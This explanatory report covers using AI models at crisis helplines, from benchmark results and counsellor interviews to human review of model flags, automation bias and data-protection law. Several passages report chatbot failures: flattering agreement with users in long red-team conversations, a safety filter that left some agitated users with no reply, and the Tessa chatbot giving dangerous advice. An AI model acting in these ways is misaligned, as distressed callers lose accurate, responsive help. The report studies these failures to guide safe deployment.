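| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

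Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but left out a step towards getting help. The model had offered some way to reach a person in 94.5% of them, but in 18% its final reply included none. Models did hardly any better when the danger was more urgent, scoring 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

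The benchmark tested general-purpose chatbots that had ordinary instructions, and it was designed around American crisis services. Someone already in a helpline's queue doesn't need a phone number, so the low scores for calming the situation are more worrying here than those for pointing to help. Better instructions might raise the scores. When Rein and colleagues showed models a criterion they had failed, the models could nearly always pick out which of two replies met it, although they hadn't preferred that reply when they compared the two without seeing the criterion. But when the researchers gave models their own account of what had been missing, the next reply met the criterion only 53% of the time, so a helpline would have to test its instructions thoroughly.

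One model in DistressBench gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but under 1% of those about planning suicide. An agitated caller who gets no reply from a helpline may well conclude that nobody wants to listen.

Longer conversations carry further risks. Testers tried to make one model misbehave in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 contained at least one violation, most often flattering agreement with the user. A welcome service that expects two-minute conversations could face ones of this length when the queue is long.

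The helpline must also control which version of the model callers use. The US National Eating Disorders Association had to withdraw its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dangerous advice. WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help* quotes the association's explanation that the company hosting Tessa had added generative AI without telling the association. Until then, the chatbot had used only a script researchers had written. A contract should forbid such changes without the helpline's approval, and staff should repeat their safety tests after every update.

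### What crisis-line workers think

For *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, Greaves and Colucci (2025) interviewed 13 volunteers and staff at Shout in May 2024 about an "artificial volunteer" that would do more than a welcome service by holding whole conversations. The participants had chosen to take part and were imagining a system none of them had used in a real crisis, so the interviews are better evidence of what could go right or wrong than of how likely either outcome is.

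Participants' main objection was that callers need to know a person cares. One volunteer said that some callers who no longer care about themselves still don't want to let down the person at the other end, and doubted that a computer could have the same effect. Another imagined a caller asking, "Why are they getting a person and I'm getting a bot?" Many callers already feel worthless, and the volunteer feared that getting a bot would confirm it. Participants also expected AI to respond poorly to people who struggle to write or whose problems don't fit the usual pattern. One said that some volunteers follow the helpline's model for handling calls perfectly and still get terrible feedback.

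Several of the same people also saw advantages. Callers often apologise for taking up a volunteer's time, and might feel less of a burden to a machine. People who have experienced sexual abuse might find it easier to begin. A volunteer support worker had noticed that counsellors often assume they know what a caller wants and forget to ask, whereas a model might ask every time. A trainer thought AI could stay with someone's pain without trying to fix everything. A volunteer said that if the queue is four hours long and a caller at risk is about to give up, talking to an AI is arguably safer than talking to nobody.

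That argument is strong, but it supports using a model only when no counsellor is available, not for callers who would otherwise reach a person within a minute.

The workers wanted callers to know when they are talking to AI, to have a choice, and to have a person watching over serious cases. Some thought callers who fear that Shout will send the police might confide more easily in a chatbot that wouldn't. But if the chatbot alerts a supervisor to serious cases, as another volunteer insisted it must, those callers again have some reason to be afraid. A helpline can't offer both this safeguard and complete confidentiality, so it should tell callers before they start that a person may read the conversation and step in.

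### What a safe handover needs

Giving someone a helpline's number is a weak form of handover. In a survey of people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) found no evidence that they went on to contact helplines, even when the chatbot had recommended it. The recommendation sometimes made their distress worse. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, describes an Irish messaging service where more people are arriving on a chatbot's advice, and they are more distressed and take longer to calm. The two findings are compatible because helplines don't see the people who ignore the recommendation. A helpline that runs its own model can avoid the problem by bringing a counsellor into the existing chat, so the caller doesn't have to make contact again.

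It is hard to decide when a model should transfer a caller to a counsellor, because callers want different things. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people to rank six ways an AI could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Connecting the person to a human immediately was the first choice of 22% and the last choice of 25%. The study also scored how strongly each person preferred being directed to help over continuing to talk with the AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with such thoughts +0.54, and those with two or more signs of risk only +0.07. A sudden transfer could therefore drive away some of the callers who most need a counsellor.

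A helpline can separate alerting a counsellor from transferring the caller. As soon as a caller mentions suicide, the model alerts a counsellor, who starts reading the conversation and can judge whether to join at once or let the caller finish a thought. Callers who ask for a person should get the next free counsellor without having to give a reason. The system should also alert a counsellor if the model's reply is blocked or empty, or if there is any sign that the model has misunderstood the caller.

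While the caller waits, the model should give an honest estimate of the wait and should not imply that a person is already there. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* recommends that chatbots help people think of someone they could contact and work out what to say to them. That could be a good use of a long wait, as long as the caller keeps their place in the queue. Callers to Women's Refuge may have an abusive partner nearby, so the model should first ask them whether it is safe to chat.

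A counsellor who takes over a conversation needs to catch up quickly. At 113, counsellors often opened the suggestion tool just after a colleague had passed them a conversation, and Salmi and colleagues think this may show a need for summaries. But a summary can lose or misrepresent the tone of what a caller wrote. *Generative AI for pre-consultation mental health triage in disorders of gut-brain interaction* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for clinics that treat gut disorders. For sensitive subjects, the design shows the patient's own words before the summary and requires the clinician to confirm having read them. It also marks passages that the model was unsure how to interpret. A helpline could similarly show the caller's two or three most serious messages, followed by a few lines of summary. The counsellor can then open by mentioning what the caller has already explained,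 so that the caller doesn't have to repeat it and can correct any mistake.

Zeng and colleagues also list what a service must settle before it lets a model collect information about serious risk. It has to name the role responsible for responding, set a time limit for the response, choose how the alert will arrive, and decide who takes over if the responder is unavailable. Their example of a time limit is four hours, which may suit a clinic but is far too long for a helpline. The 988 network already moves an unanswered text or chat to a backup centre after about five minutes. That is a better starting point, but a caller who has told a model about an immediate plan should wait less.

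The backup has to be a person who is on shift, because a second alert could also go unread. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a service unable to guarantee a response shouldn't use automated questions to collect such information, since a disclosure that nobody acts on may leave the patient in more danger. A helpline would therefore need to check its night and holiday staffing before letting a model ask callers about suicide.

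## What human review catches and what it misses

A reviewer who responds to every alert can still misjudge some of them. A helpline can measure how often reviewers make mistakes, just as it can with models. Adding a reviewer can reduce or increase the number of high-risk callers the helpline misses, depending on how it combines the reviewer's judgments with the model's.

### Combining a model with a reviewer

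Suppose a model and a reviewer each have a sensitivity of 90%. If staff review only the callers the model flags, they recognise a high-risk caller only when the model raises a flag and the reviewer agrees, so the combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is lower than the model's own sensitivity because the reviewer can dismiss a correct flag but never sees the callers the model missed. If either can raise the alarm, a high-risk caller is missed only when both are wrong, so the combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

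The table applies these figures to 10,000 calls, 125 of them from high-risk callers, which is the rough share for Hangzhou.

| Arrangement | High-risk callers found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 112–113 | 12–13 | 988 | 10% |
| Reviewer sees only flagged callers | 101 | 24 | 99 | 51% |
| Either can raise the alarm | 124 | 1 | 1,876 | 6% |

The last arrangement finds nearly everyone, but it produces almost twice as many false alarms as the model alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. If the counsellor only asks one more question, finding 11 more callers is well worth 1,876 unnecessary questions. If an alarm could lead to a police visit, the helpline should require a person to review it first and accept that the reviewer will reject some correct flags.

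The last arrangement also requires a person to assess all 10,000 callers. Counsellors already assess everyone they talk to, so this adds little work when a model gives a second opinion during a conversation. A helpline can't use this arrangement when a model ranks the queue, because no person has read the opening messages yet.

The figures of 81% and 99% hold only if the model and the reviewer make their mistakes independently, and often they don't. They read the same words, so a caller who hides a plan may deceive both. A model trained on counsellors' ratings probably misses some of what they miss, and a reviewer who sees the model's rating first may adopt it.

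Even a little overlap between the callers the model misses and those the reviewer misses reduces the benefit of using both. Suppose 5% of high-risk callers give no sign of danger, so neither the model nor the reviewer can recognise them, and the two make their other mistakes independently. Each still has an overall sensitivity of 90%. If either can raise the alarm, together they miss six or seven of the 125 high-risk callers, instead of the one they would miss if all their mistakes were independent, and the combined sensitivity falls from 99% to about 95%. If they always missed the same people, it would be 90%, no better than either alone.

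A helpline can make the reviewer and the model less likely to make the same mistakes by giving the reviewer information the model lacks, such as the call recording or the caller's earlier contacts. It can also hide the model's rating until the reviewer has recorded their own.

### How much work the flags create

In this example the model flags 1,100 of the 10,000 calls. At three minutes each, checking them takes 55 hours, or about half an hour for every high-risk caller the model finds. At the same rates, the Hangzhou helpline, with 21,527 calls in 2023, would need about 118 hours a year, which seems manageable. But 988 received 460,264 phone calls in September 2025 alone. Checking the flags would have taken about 2,500 hours that month, the work of about 16 full-time employees in a network already short of staff.

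Three minutes per flag is also optimistic. A person reads about 700 words in that time, while the average Hangzhou transcript has 6,500. Reading every flagged transcript in full would take about 500 hours instead of 55. A reviewer with three minutes has to rely on passages that software selected. If the software omits the message where the caller explains that an alarming sentence was a song lyric, the reviewer will probably make the same mistake as the model.

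The total number of flags also doesn't show when they occur. Flags are most frequent when the most people are contacting the helpline, which is when supervisors have the least time to read them. A helpline should therefore plan for its busiest hour and decide in advance which flags can wait until the next day.

### Finding the callers nobody flagged

Reviewers who check only the flagged calls will miss the 12 or 13 high-risk callers among the other 8,900. Many services would spot-check some unflagged calls at random, but a sample of 500 would include only 0.7 of these callers on average, and about half of such samples would include none. Reading 500 transcripts in full would take about 225 hours, four times as long as the quick check of all the flags.

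A sample with no missed callers isn't very reassuring either. With 95% confidence, it rules out only a rate above about 0.6%, or 53 missed callers among the 8,900. The model's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 68% even when the spot check finds no missed callers.

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) adds that sampling catches errors only after decisions have taken effect, and can entirely miss errors that affect a small group. It recommends samples that cover different groups of people, with more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

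A helpline can find more missed callers by reviewing more of the calls that the model almost flagged. Suppose 8 of 12 missed callers are among the 900 unflagged calls with the highest scores, and the other 4 are among the remaining 8,000. A supervisor who reads 400 calls from the upper group and 100 from the lower one will find 3.6 missed callers on average, about five times as many as in a random sample of 500. To estimate the total, the supervisor counts each missed caller from the upper group as 2.25 (900 ÷ 400) and each one from the lower group as 80 (8,000 ÷ 100). Finding just one in the lower group therefore adds 80 to the estimate, when the true total is 12. But leaving that group out would be worse, because it contains the missed callers whom the model scored lowest.

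Other calls are worth reviewing because a counsellor rated the caller's risk higher than the model did, the caller contacted the helpline again the next day in a worse state, or the caller left the queue before anyone answered. Reading these calls is a good way to find mistakes, but it can't show how common mistakes are, because the calls aren't typical.

A helpline can estimate how many high-risk callers both the model and the counsellors missed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose there are 125 high-risk callers, and the model and the counsellors, working separately, each find 112 of them. After a senior reviewer removes the false alarms, 101 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 112 × 112 ÷ 101, or about 124. The method assumes that the model and the counsellors make errors independently. If 5% of high-risk callers give no sign of danger, both will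 miss them, and the estimate will fall by six or seven because it leaves those callers out.

None of these methods measures how often reviewers miss something. Airports measure this with software that occasionally inserts a fictional threat into the X-ray images of luggage, then shows the screener whether they caught it. The European Union report recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert when real failures are rare. A helpline could mix invented transcripts, with known risk levels, into the finished conversations that supervisors review. It shouldn't add invented callers to the live queue, because real callers would have to wait behind them.

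Software can also check every call instead of a sample. Centerstone, a US provider that answers 988 calls, uses a Zoom product that listens to calls and completes quality audits. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Inside Centerstone's strategy to manage high-acuity 988 calls* mentions two of its measures, the time until the first question about risk and the share of the call in which the caller is speaking. These would quickly reveal a counsellor who never asks about suicide, but not one who asks on time and misunderstands the answer.

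### When the model's advice is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't point out. At a helpline, a counsellor might raise a caller's risk level because of a false flag, or stop asking about suicide because no flag has appeared.

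The second mistake is more dangerous, and a helpline's figures make it more likely. In the example, only one flag in ten is correct, so counsellors soon learn to question flags. But more than 99.8% of calls without a flag are from people who aren't at high risk, so after a few months a counsellor could reasonably come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that the caller is safe.

Experiments mostly test whether people follow wrong advice, and many of the best involve doctors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) set a task that resembles a helpline's, because participants read text with a risk estimate attached. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) assessed 15 invented breast cases from written reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each estimate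 had a correct version and a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version.

Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was misleading. When the patient had cancer and the estimate was misleadingly low, their accuracy was 48%, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. Residents in their last two years barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. Each group had only ten people. Nobody worked without AI, so the drop combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Still, a volunteer with about 30 hours of training is probably more like the junior residents than the senior ones.

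Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025.

All 44 doctors in that trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger, because the average includes three cases without planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course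 may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop the errors from lowering scores.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped here too, but much less than in the residents' study.

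People outside medicine also follow bad advice from AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that these professionals were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A helpline therefore can't assume that reviewers will notice if a model underrates the risk to a particular group, such as older men.

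Some of this evidence may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks like those they do at work. Three other studies of this kind did find automation bias, but the effects were much weaker. Counsellors who care about the person they are talking to may well be more careful than paid online participants. But the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice even though they were working in their own field.

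Experience may not always protect people from relying too much on AI. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians went along with an AI system's predictions 86% of the time on average, and the more experienced ones complied more. With only ten people, that difference could easily be chance, but a helpline should still include its experienced staff in testing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A helpline therefore encourages counsellors to accept a model's rating if they can accept it with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it. A fairer design would require the same short note for either choice.

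### Whether explanations help reviewers

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers spot a model's mistakes goes both ways, and the form of the explanation seems to matter.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but both differences could be due to chance.

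The list of alternative diagnoses was the most misleading format. When both GPT-4's top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the plain answer or the step-by-step reasoning. A list may look thorough enough that people stop thinking of their own alternatives.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their results support this only partly, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the plain answer. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases that GPT-4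 got equally right or wrong in every format.

Other experiments are just as mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians made estimates alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations too. The explanations didn't significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or how much they said they trusted it. The European Union report describes a 2021 experiment closer to mental health care, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

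*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, which may reconcile some of these results. A highlighted patch on an X-ray or a short quote is easy to check. A paragraph about why a caller's losses add up to a high risk is much harder, because the reviewer would have to repeat the whole assessment. Even an easy check only covers what the explanation mentions, so a quote can help a counsellor dismiss a false flag but can't reveal a danger the model overlooked.

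### Alarm fatigue and loss of skill

People who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore the correct ones. This is the opposite of automation bias, but a helpline can have both problems at once if its staff dismiss flags too easily and also trust the absence of a flag too much.

If one flag in ten is correct, a supervisor who checks 20 flags in a shift has about a one-in-eight chance of finding no high-risk callers. After a few such shifts, the supervisor may read flags less carefully. If this reduces the reviewer's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, the combined sensitivity of the model and the reviewer falls from 81% to 63%. This alarm fatigue may be less of a problem where most flags are correct. At the American telehealth provider where 66% of the system's flags were correct, specialists responded to flags within a minute.

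Combining repeated flags from one conversation into a single alert reduces the number of alarms without lowering sensitivity. Telling staff in advance that nine in ten flags will be false can also help keep them from taking a run of false alarms as proof that the tool is broken.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that an AI tool may improve people's results while they use it but weaken their ability to do the task without it. It also cites experiments in which people repeated an AI system's biases in later decisions they made alone. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

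This evidence comes from other kinds of work, so it is unknown how quickly a counsellor's skills would fade. New volunteers are probably most at risk, because they may never learn to assess a caller without the model. If counsellors absorb a model's biases, their ratings will also become worse training data, and the next version will learn the same mistakes from them. A helpline could have everyone work some shifts without the model and test them each year on invented transcripts to see whether their ability to recognise risk has changed. These shifts would also prepare staff for times when the model stops working.

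### When better triage leads to more hang-ups

Callers compete for the same counsellors. *When AI Listens First* studies this with a queueing model, a mathematical description of how people arrive, wait, get help or give up. In the model, every caller first talks to an AI system, which assesses their risk, offers emotional support, and then passes some callers on to human counsellors. The main result is that neither more accurate triage nor better emotional support necessarily improves outcomes once waiting and hang-ups are counted.

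Making the AI more sensitive can reduce the number of high-risk callers who reach a counsellor. As a simplified example, suppose 100 people an hour talk to the AI, 10 of them at high risk, and the counsellors can take 20 callers an hour. At first, the AI passes on 8 high-risk callers and 12 others, and all 20 reach a counsellor. The developers then make it more sensitive, and it passes on 9 high-risk callers and 27 others. The counsellors can still take only 20 of these 36 callers. If everyone in the queue is equally likely to hang up, only 5 high-risk callers reach a counsellor instead of 8.

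That change arguably wasn't an improvement, because it also produced more false alarms, but even an AI that is better in every respect can have mixed effects. Suppose it finds all 10 high-risk callers and still passes on only 12 others. Then 22 people are waiting for 20 places, and about 9 high-risk callers reach a counsellor, one more than at first. The tenth hangs up and has nobody to talk to. Before the change, the AI missed two high-risk callers, but they were still talking to it. Whether the change did more good than harm depends on how much those conversations were helping.

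Better emotional support can have a similar drawback. A caller who finds the AI comforting may keep waiting instead of hanging up, which is good for that caller but lengthens the queue for everyone behind them.

The model's other, more surprising result is that, under what the paper calls mild conditions, developers should put all their effort into either triage or emotional support rather than divide it. Which one is better depends on how effective each is and how much they reinforce each other. This doesn't justify neglecting triage, because the result concerns the best average outcome in a simplified helpline, while a real one must also meet a minimum standard of safety for each caller.

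A helpline that wants to use such a model needs to know how long its callers wait before giving up, how long conversations last, and how callers behave after talking to an AI. *A Call Center Model for Online Mental Health Support*, by de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues, provides a more detailed starting point for the human side. It models the Dutch helpline 113, including triage, and divides a counsellor's time into a warm-up, the conversation and a period to wrap up and cool down. Reviewing flags between conversations would either use up that recovery time or make the next caller wait longer.

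*From Waitlists to Well-Being* (Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, 2026) applies similar mathematics to patients who talk to a supervised AI while they wait for therapy. Its results won't transfer directly, because a therapy waiting list moves much more slowly than a helpline's queue. But both models treat time with an AI as part of the care a person receives. A helpline should do the same when it measures the effects of a new triage tool, and count the callers who hung up as well as the correct flags.

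### The argument that oversight gives cover to flawed systems

Some critics think that requiring human review can make things worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that they assume people can do this job, which nobody has properly tested. Most research suggests that people can't do it reliably. The policies then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

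The European Union report describes a Polish system for unemployed people that fits this criticism well. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers were responsible for these decisions and could officially overrule the algorithm, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

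A helpline could easily end up in the same position. It might buy a model that often misses callers at risk and reassure its board that a counsellor always makes the final decision. If a caller died after the model had rated their risk as low, an inquiry might ask why the counsellor hadn't noticed, even though the counsellor had four other conversations open.

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from badly organised review. On their view, review can work if reviewers have enough time, real authority to overrule the model, and a chance to form their own judgement before seeing the model's. The helpline must also measure how often reviewers overrule the model and whether they are right to. This reply is reasonable, but the evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

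Reviewers need enough time to read the transcript, but time alone doesn't ensure that they catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and still accepted wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports mixed findings on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. More time probably helps only if reviewers use it to read the conversation itself rather than a longer explanation from the model.

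The best evidence on authority at helplines comes from a 2026 study of 988, although it isn't about AI. Theresa Anasti and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis interviewed seven managers and 21 counsellors in Missouri about their work after 988 introduced new performance metrics. *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) reports that the counsellors sometimes exceeded the recommended call length or adapted a safety plan because the standard approach didn't suit the caller. Managers who were open about the new metrics helped keep morale high.

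These counsellors were willing to depart from a rule when they thought a caller needed it, unlike many of the Polish advisers. This is encouraging, but overruling a model may be harder. A counsellor knows that a recommended call length is a general guideline and can see when a caller needs longer. A model's risk rating appears to be about the particular caller, and a counsellor who rejects it may worry about being blamed if it turns out to be right. The study also relied on counsellors' accounts of their own work, and they may remember the times they stood up for a caller better than the times they hurried one off the phone.

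Performance targets could make careful review even harder. GAO reports that SAMHSA wanted local 988 centres to answer more than 90% of their texts and chats by September 2026. Such a target helps people who are waiting, but it also gives counsellors a reason to accept the model's rating and move on. Helplines should therefore count time spent checking flags as part of the work, and should never set a target for agreement with the model. Careful monitoring can still help. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, a related study with 97 survey responses and 28 interviews, found that quality monitoring, feedback, training and workplace culture were important in getting staff to make safety plans.

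Asking reviewers for their own judgement first has better experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. They can still change a correct answer to a wrong one afterwards, so the helpline should save both the first answer and the final one. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes such changes as a way to measure automation bias. The helpline would count how often a counsellor changed a correct rating to a wrong one after seeing the model's wrong rating. This takes a few seconds per caller, and a senior reviewer has to settle a sample of the disagreements.

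Override rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) reports near-universal acceptance of an AI assistant among crisis counsellors at a text service in India. Either result could mean that the software was excellent or that people had stopped checking its output.

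A helpline can estimate the override rate to expect. In the example with 1,100 flags, a reviewer with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would confirm about 200 and reject the other 900, an override rate of 82%. If staff confirmed 95% of the flags, they would be approving hundreds of false ones. But a supervisor who was tired of false alarms and rejected every flag would have an override rate of 100%, which doesn't look very different from 82%. The helpline needs invented transcripts with known answers to distinguish that supervisor from a careful reviewer.

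Green would go further and require a government, before adopting an algorithm, to explain in writing why it is suitable, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval of this justification. A public vote would be excessive for a small charity, but a helpline could publish its evidence and ask former callers and counsellors to comment. The most useful evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns shifts to work with or without the model and mixes the same invented transcripts into the review work of both groups. If staff with the model recognise no more high-risk callers than staff without it, the helpline has no good reason to use it for risk assessment, however carefully people review its flags.

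## Legal duties on data, explanation and oversight

A helpline that has good evidence its model works must also show that using the model is lawful. The rules vary by country, and several changed in 2025 and 2026.

Suppose a charity runs a text helpline where an LLM reads each caller's first three messages and scores their risk from 0 to 100. The software then moves the callers with the highest scores to the front of the queue. Supervisors can also move callers up, but nobody approves each change the software makes. One busy night, a 15-year-old gets a score of 22 and waits 40 minutes. The charity's legal duties would differ depending on whether it was in Dublin, London, Chicago or Hangzhou.

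| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Personal data and automated decisions | In application since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | The same | New rules on automated decisions since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | AI systems, with stricter duties for high-risk uses | Some duties apply, but most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
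| HIPAA (US) | Health information held by certain organisations | In force |
| 42 CFR Part 2 (US) | Records of treatment for substance use | Amended rule binding since 16 February 2026 |
| Personal Information Protection Law (China) | Personal data and automated decisions | In force since November 2021 |
| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | Therapy offered to people in Illinois | In force since August 2025 |

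### Grounds for using callers' data in Europe

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health. A message about suicidal thoughts qualifies, and a record showing only that someone texted a helpline may qualify too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data gets this protection even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. In 2024 the court applied the same approach to customers' orders from an online pharmacy.

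A helpline therefore needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as consent or legitimate interests, and a second ground under Article 9 for the health data. Four Article 9 grounds could plausibly cover the invented ranking system, but each has a drawback.

| Article 9 ground | Difficulty for a helpline |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Callers must be free to refuse, which is doubtful if refusing means they get no help |
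| Vital interests | It applies only if the caller is physically or legally unable to consent |
| Health or social care | The people handling the data must be under a duty of secrecy, which may not cover volunteers |
| Substantial public interest | An EU or national law has to provide for the use |

In the UK, paragraph 17 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 fits the last ground. It allows confidential counselling and support services to use sensitive data without consent in three situations: the caller can't consent, the service can't reasonably be expected to obtain consent, or asking would harm the service. Shout relies on this paragraph to provide its service. It cites legitimate interests and the protection of life as its grounds for ranking its queue, which it does with technology from Crisis Text Line.

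Ranking fits paragraph 17 fairly well, because a consent form would delay the callers the ranking is meant to help. A critic could reply that the use must also be necessary, and that a helpline can answer people in order of arrival instead. This objection is strong when waits are short but weak during a surge. Product development fits much less well, because the helpline could ask for consent after the conversation.

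The example helpline must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires for large-scale use of health data. In the assessment, the helpline must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to callers and how the helpline will reduce them. Where appropriate, it should ask callers or their representatives for their views. If the remaining risk is high, it must consult the regulator before using the system.

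A 15-year-old who contacts a helpline doesn't necessarily need a parent's permission. The GDPR sets a minimum age, between 13 and 16 depending on the country, for children to consent to online services by themselves. Under its preamble, however, parental consent should not be necessary for counselling offered directly to a child, and the UK wrote this exception into its Data Protection Act 2018. It would be hard to justify applying the exception to training a commercial model on the child's messages.

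Redaction takes a conversation outside the GDPR only if nobody can reasonably identify the caller any more. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on coded comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy. It held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A university that receives redacted conversations could therefore argue that they are anonymous in its hands. The helpline still holds the phone numbers, so it must treat the same conversations as personal data. Under the ruling, it must also tell callers about such recipients when it collects their data.

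A recipient with an LLM and web access may be able to identify people in ways this argument doesn't cover. The fine-tuned model can be personal data too. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. A helpline that wants to share its model therefore has a legal reason to test whether the model has memorised personal data.

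### When American health privacy law applies

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health insurers, clearing houses that process medical claims, and care providers who send certain transactions electronically, such as bills to an insurer. It also covers contractors who handle patient data for them. It does not cover everything said about health, though many people assume it does.

A volunteer text line that never bills anyone is usually outside HIPAA. A 988 centre run by a mental health clinic that bills Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, is probably covered, unless the clinic has formally separated its helpline from the parts that HIPAA covers. Two people who tell 988 the same thing can therefore have different legal protection because the network routed them to different centres.

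If HIPAA covers the example helpline, the helpline needs a contract with any outside company that runs its LLM. The contract has to limit what the company does with the messages and require it to protect them. HIPAA stops applying once data is de-identified. A helpline can de-identify messages by removing 18 kinds of identifier, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could still identify someone. The list includes names, most dates and "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". Lawyers could disagree about whether being the only girl on a school wrestling team is such a characteristic. A helpline can instead have a qualified expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small, which suits long personal stories better.

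42 CFR Part 2 is stricter but narrower. It protects the records of federally assisted programmes that provide, and present themselves as providing, diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use. Tax-exempt status is enough to count as federally assisted, so a charity's drug and alcohol helpline that refers callers to treatment could easily be covered. A general crisis line usually isn't, even if many callers mention drinking, because it doesn't present itself as a substance use service.

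The amended Part 2 rule lets patients consent once to the use and disclosure of their records for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. Using those records against them in legal proceedings still normally requires their consent or a court order. A model that infers drug use from a conversation and writes it into the record could therefore create some of the helpline's most closely protected data.

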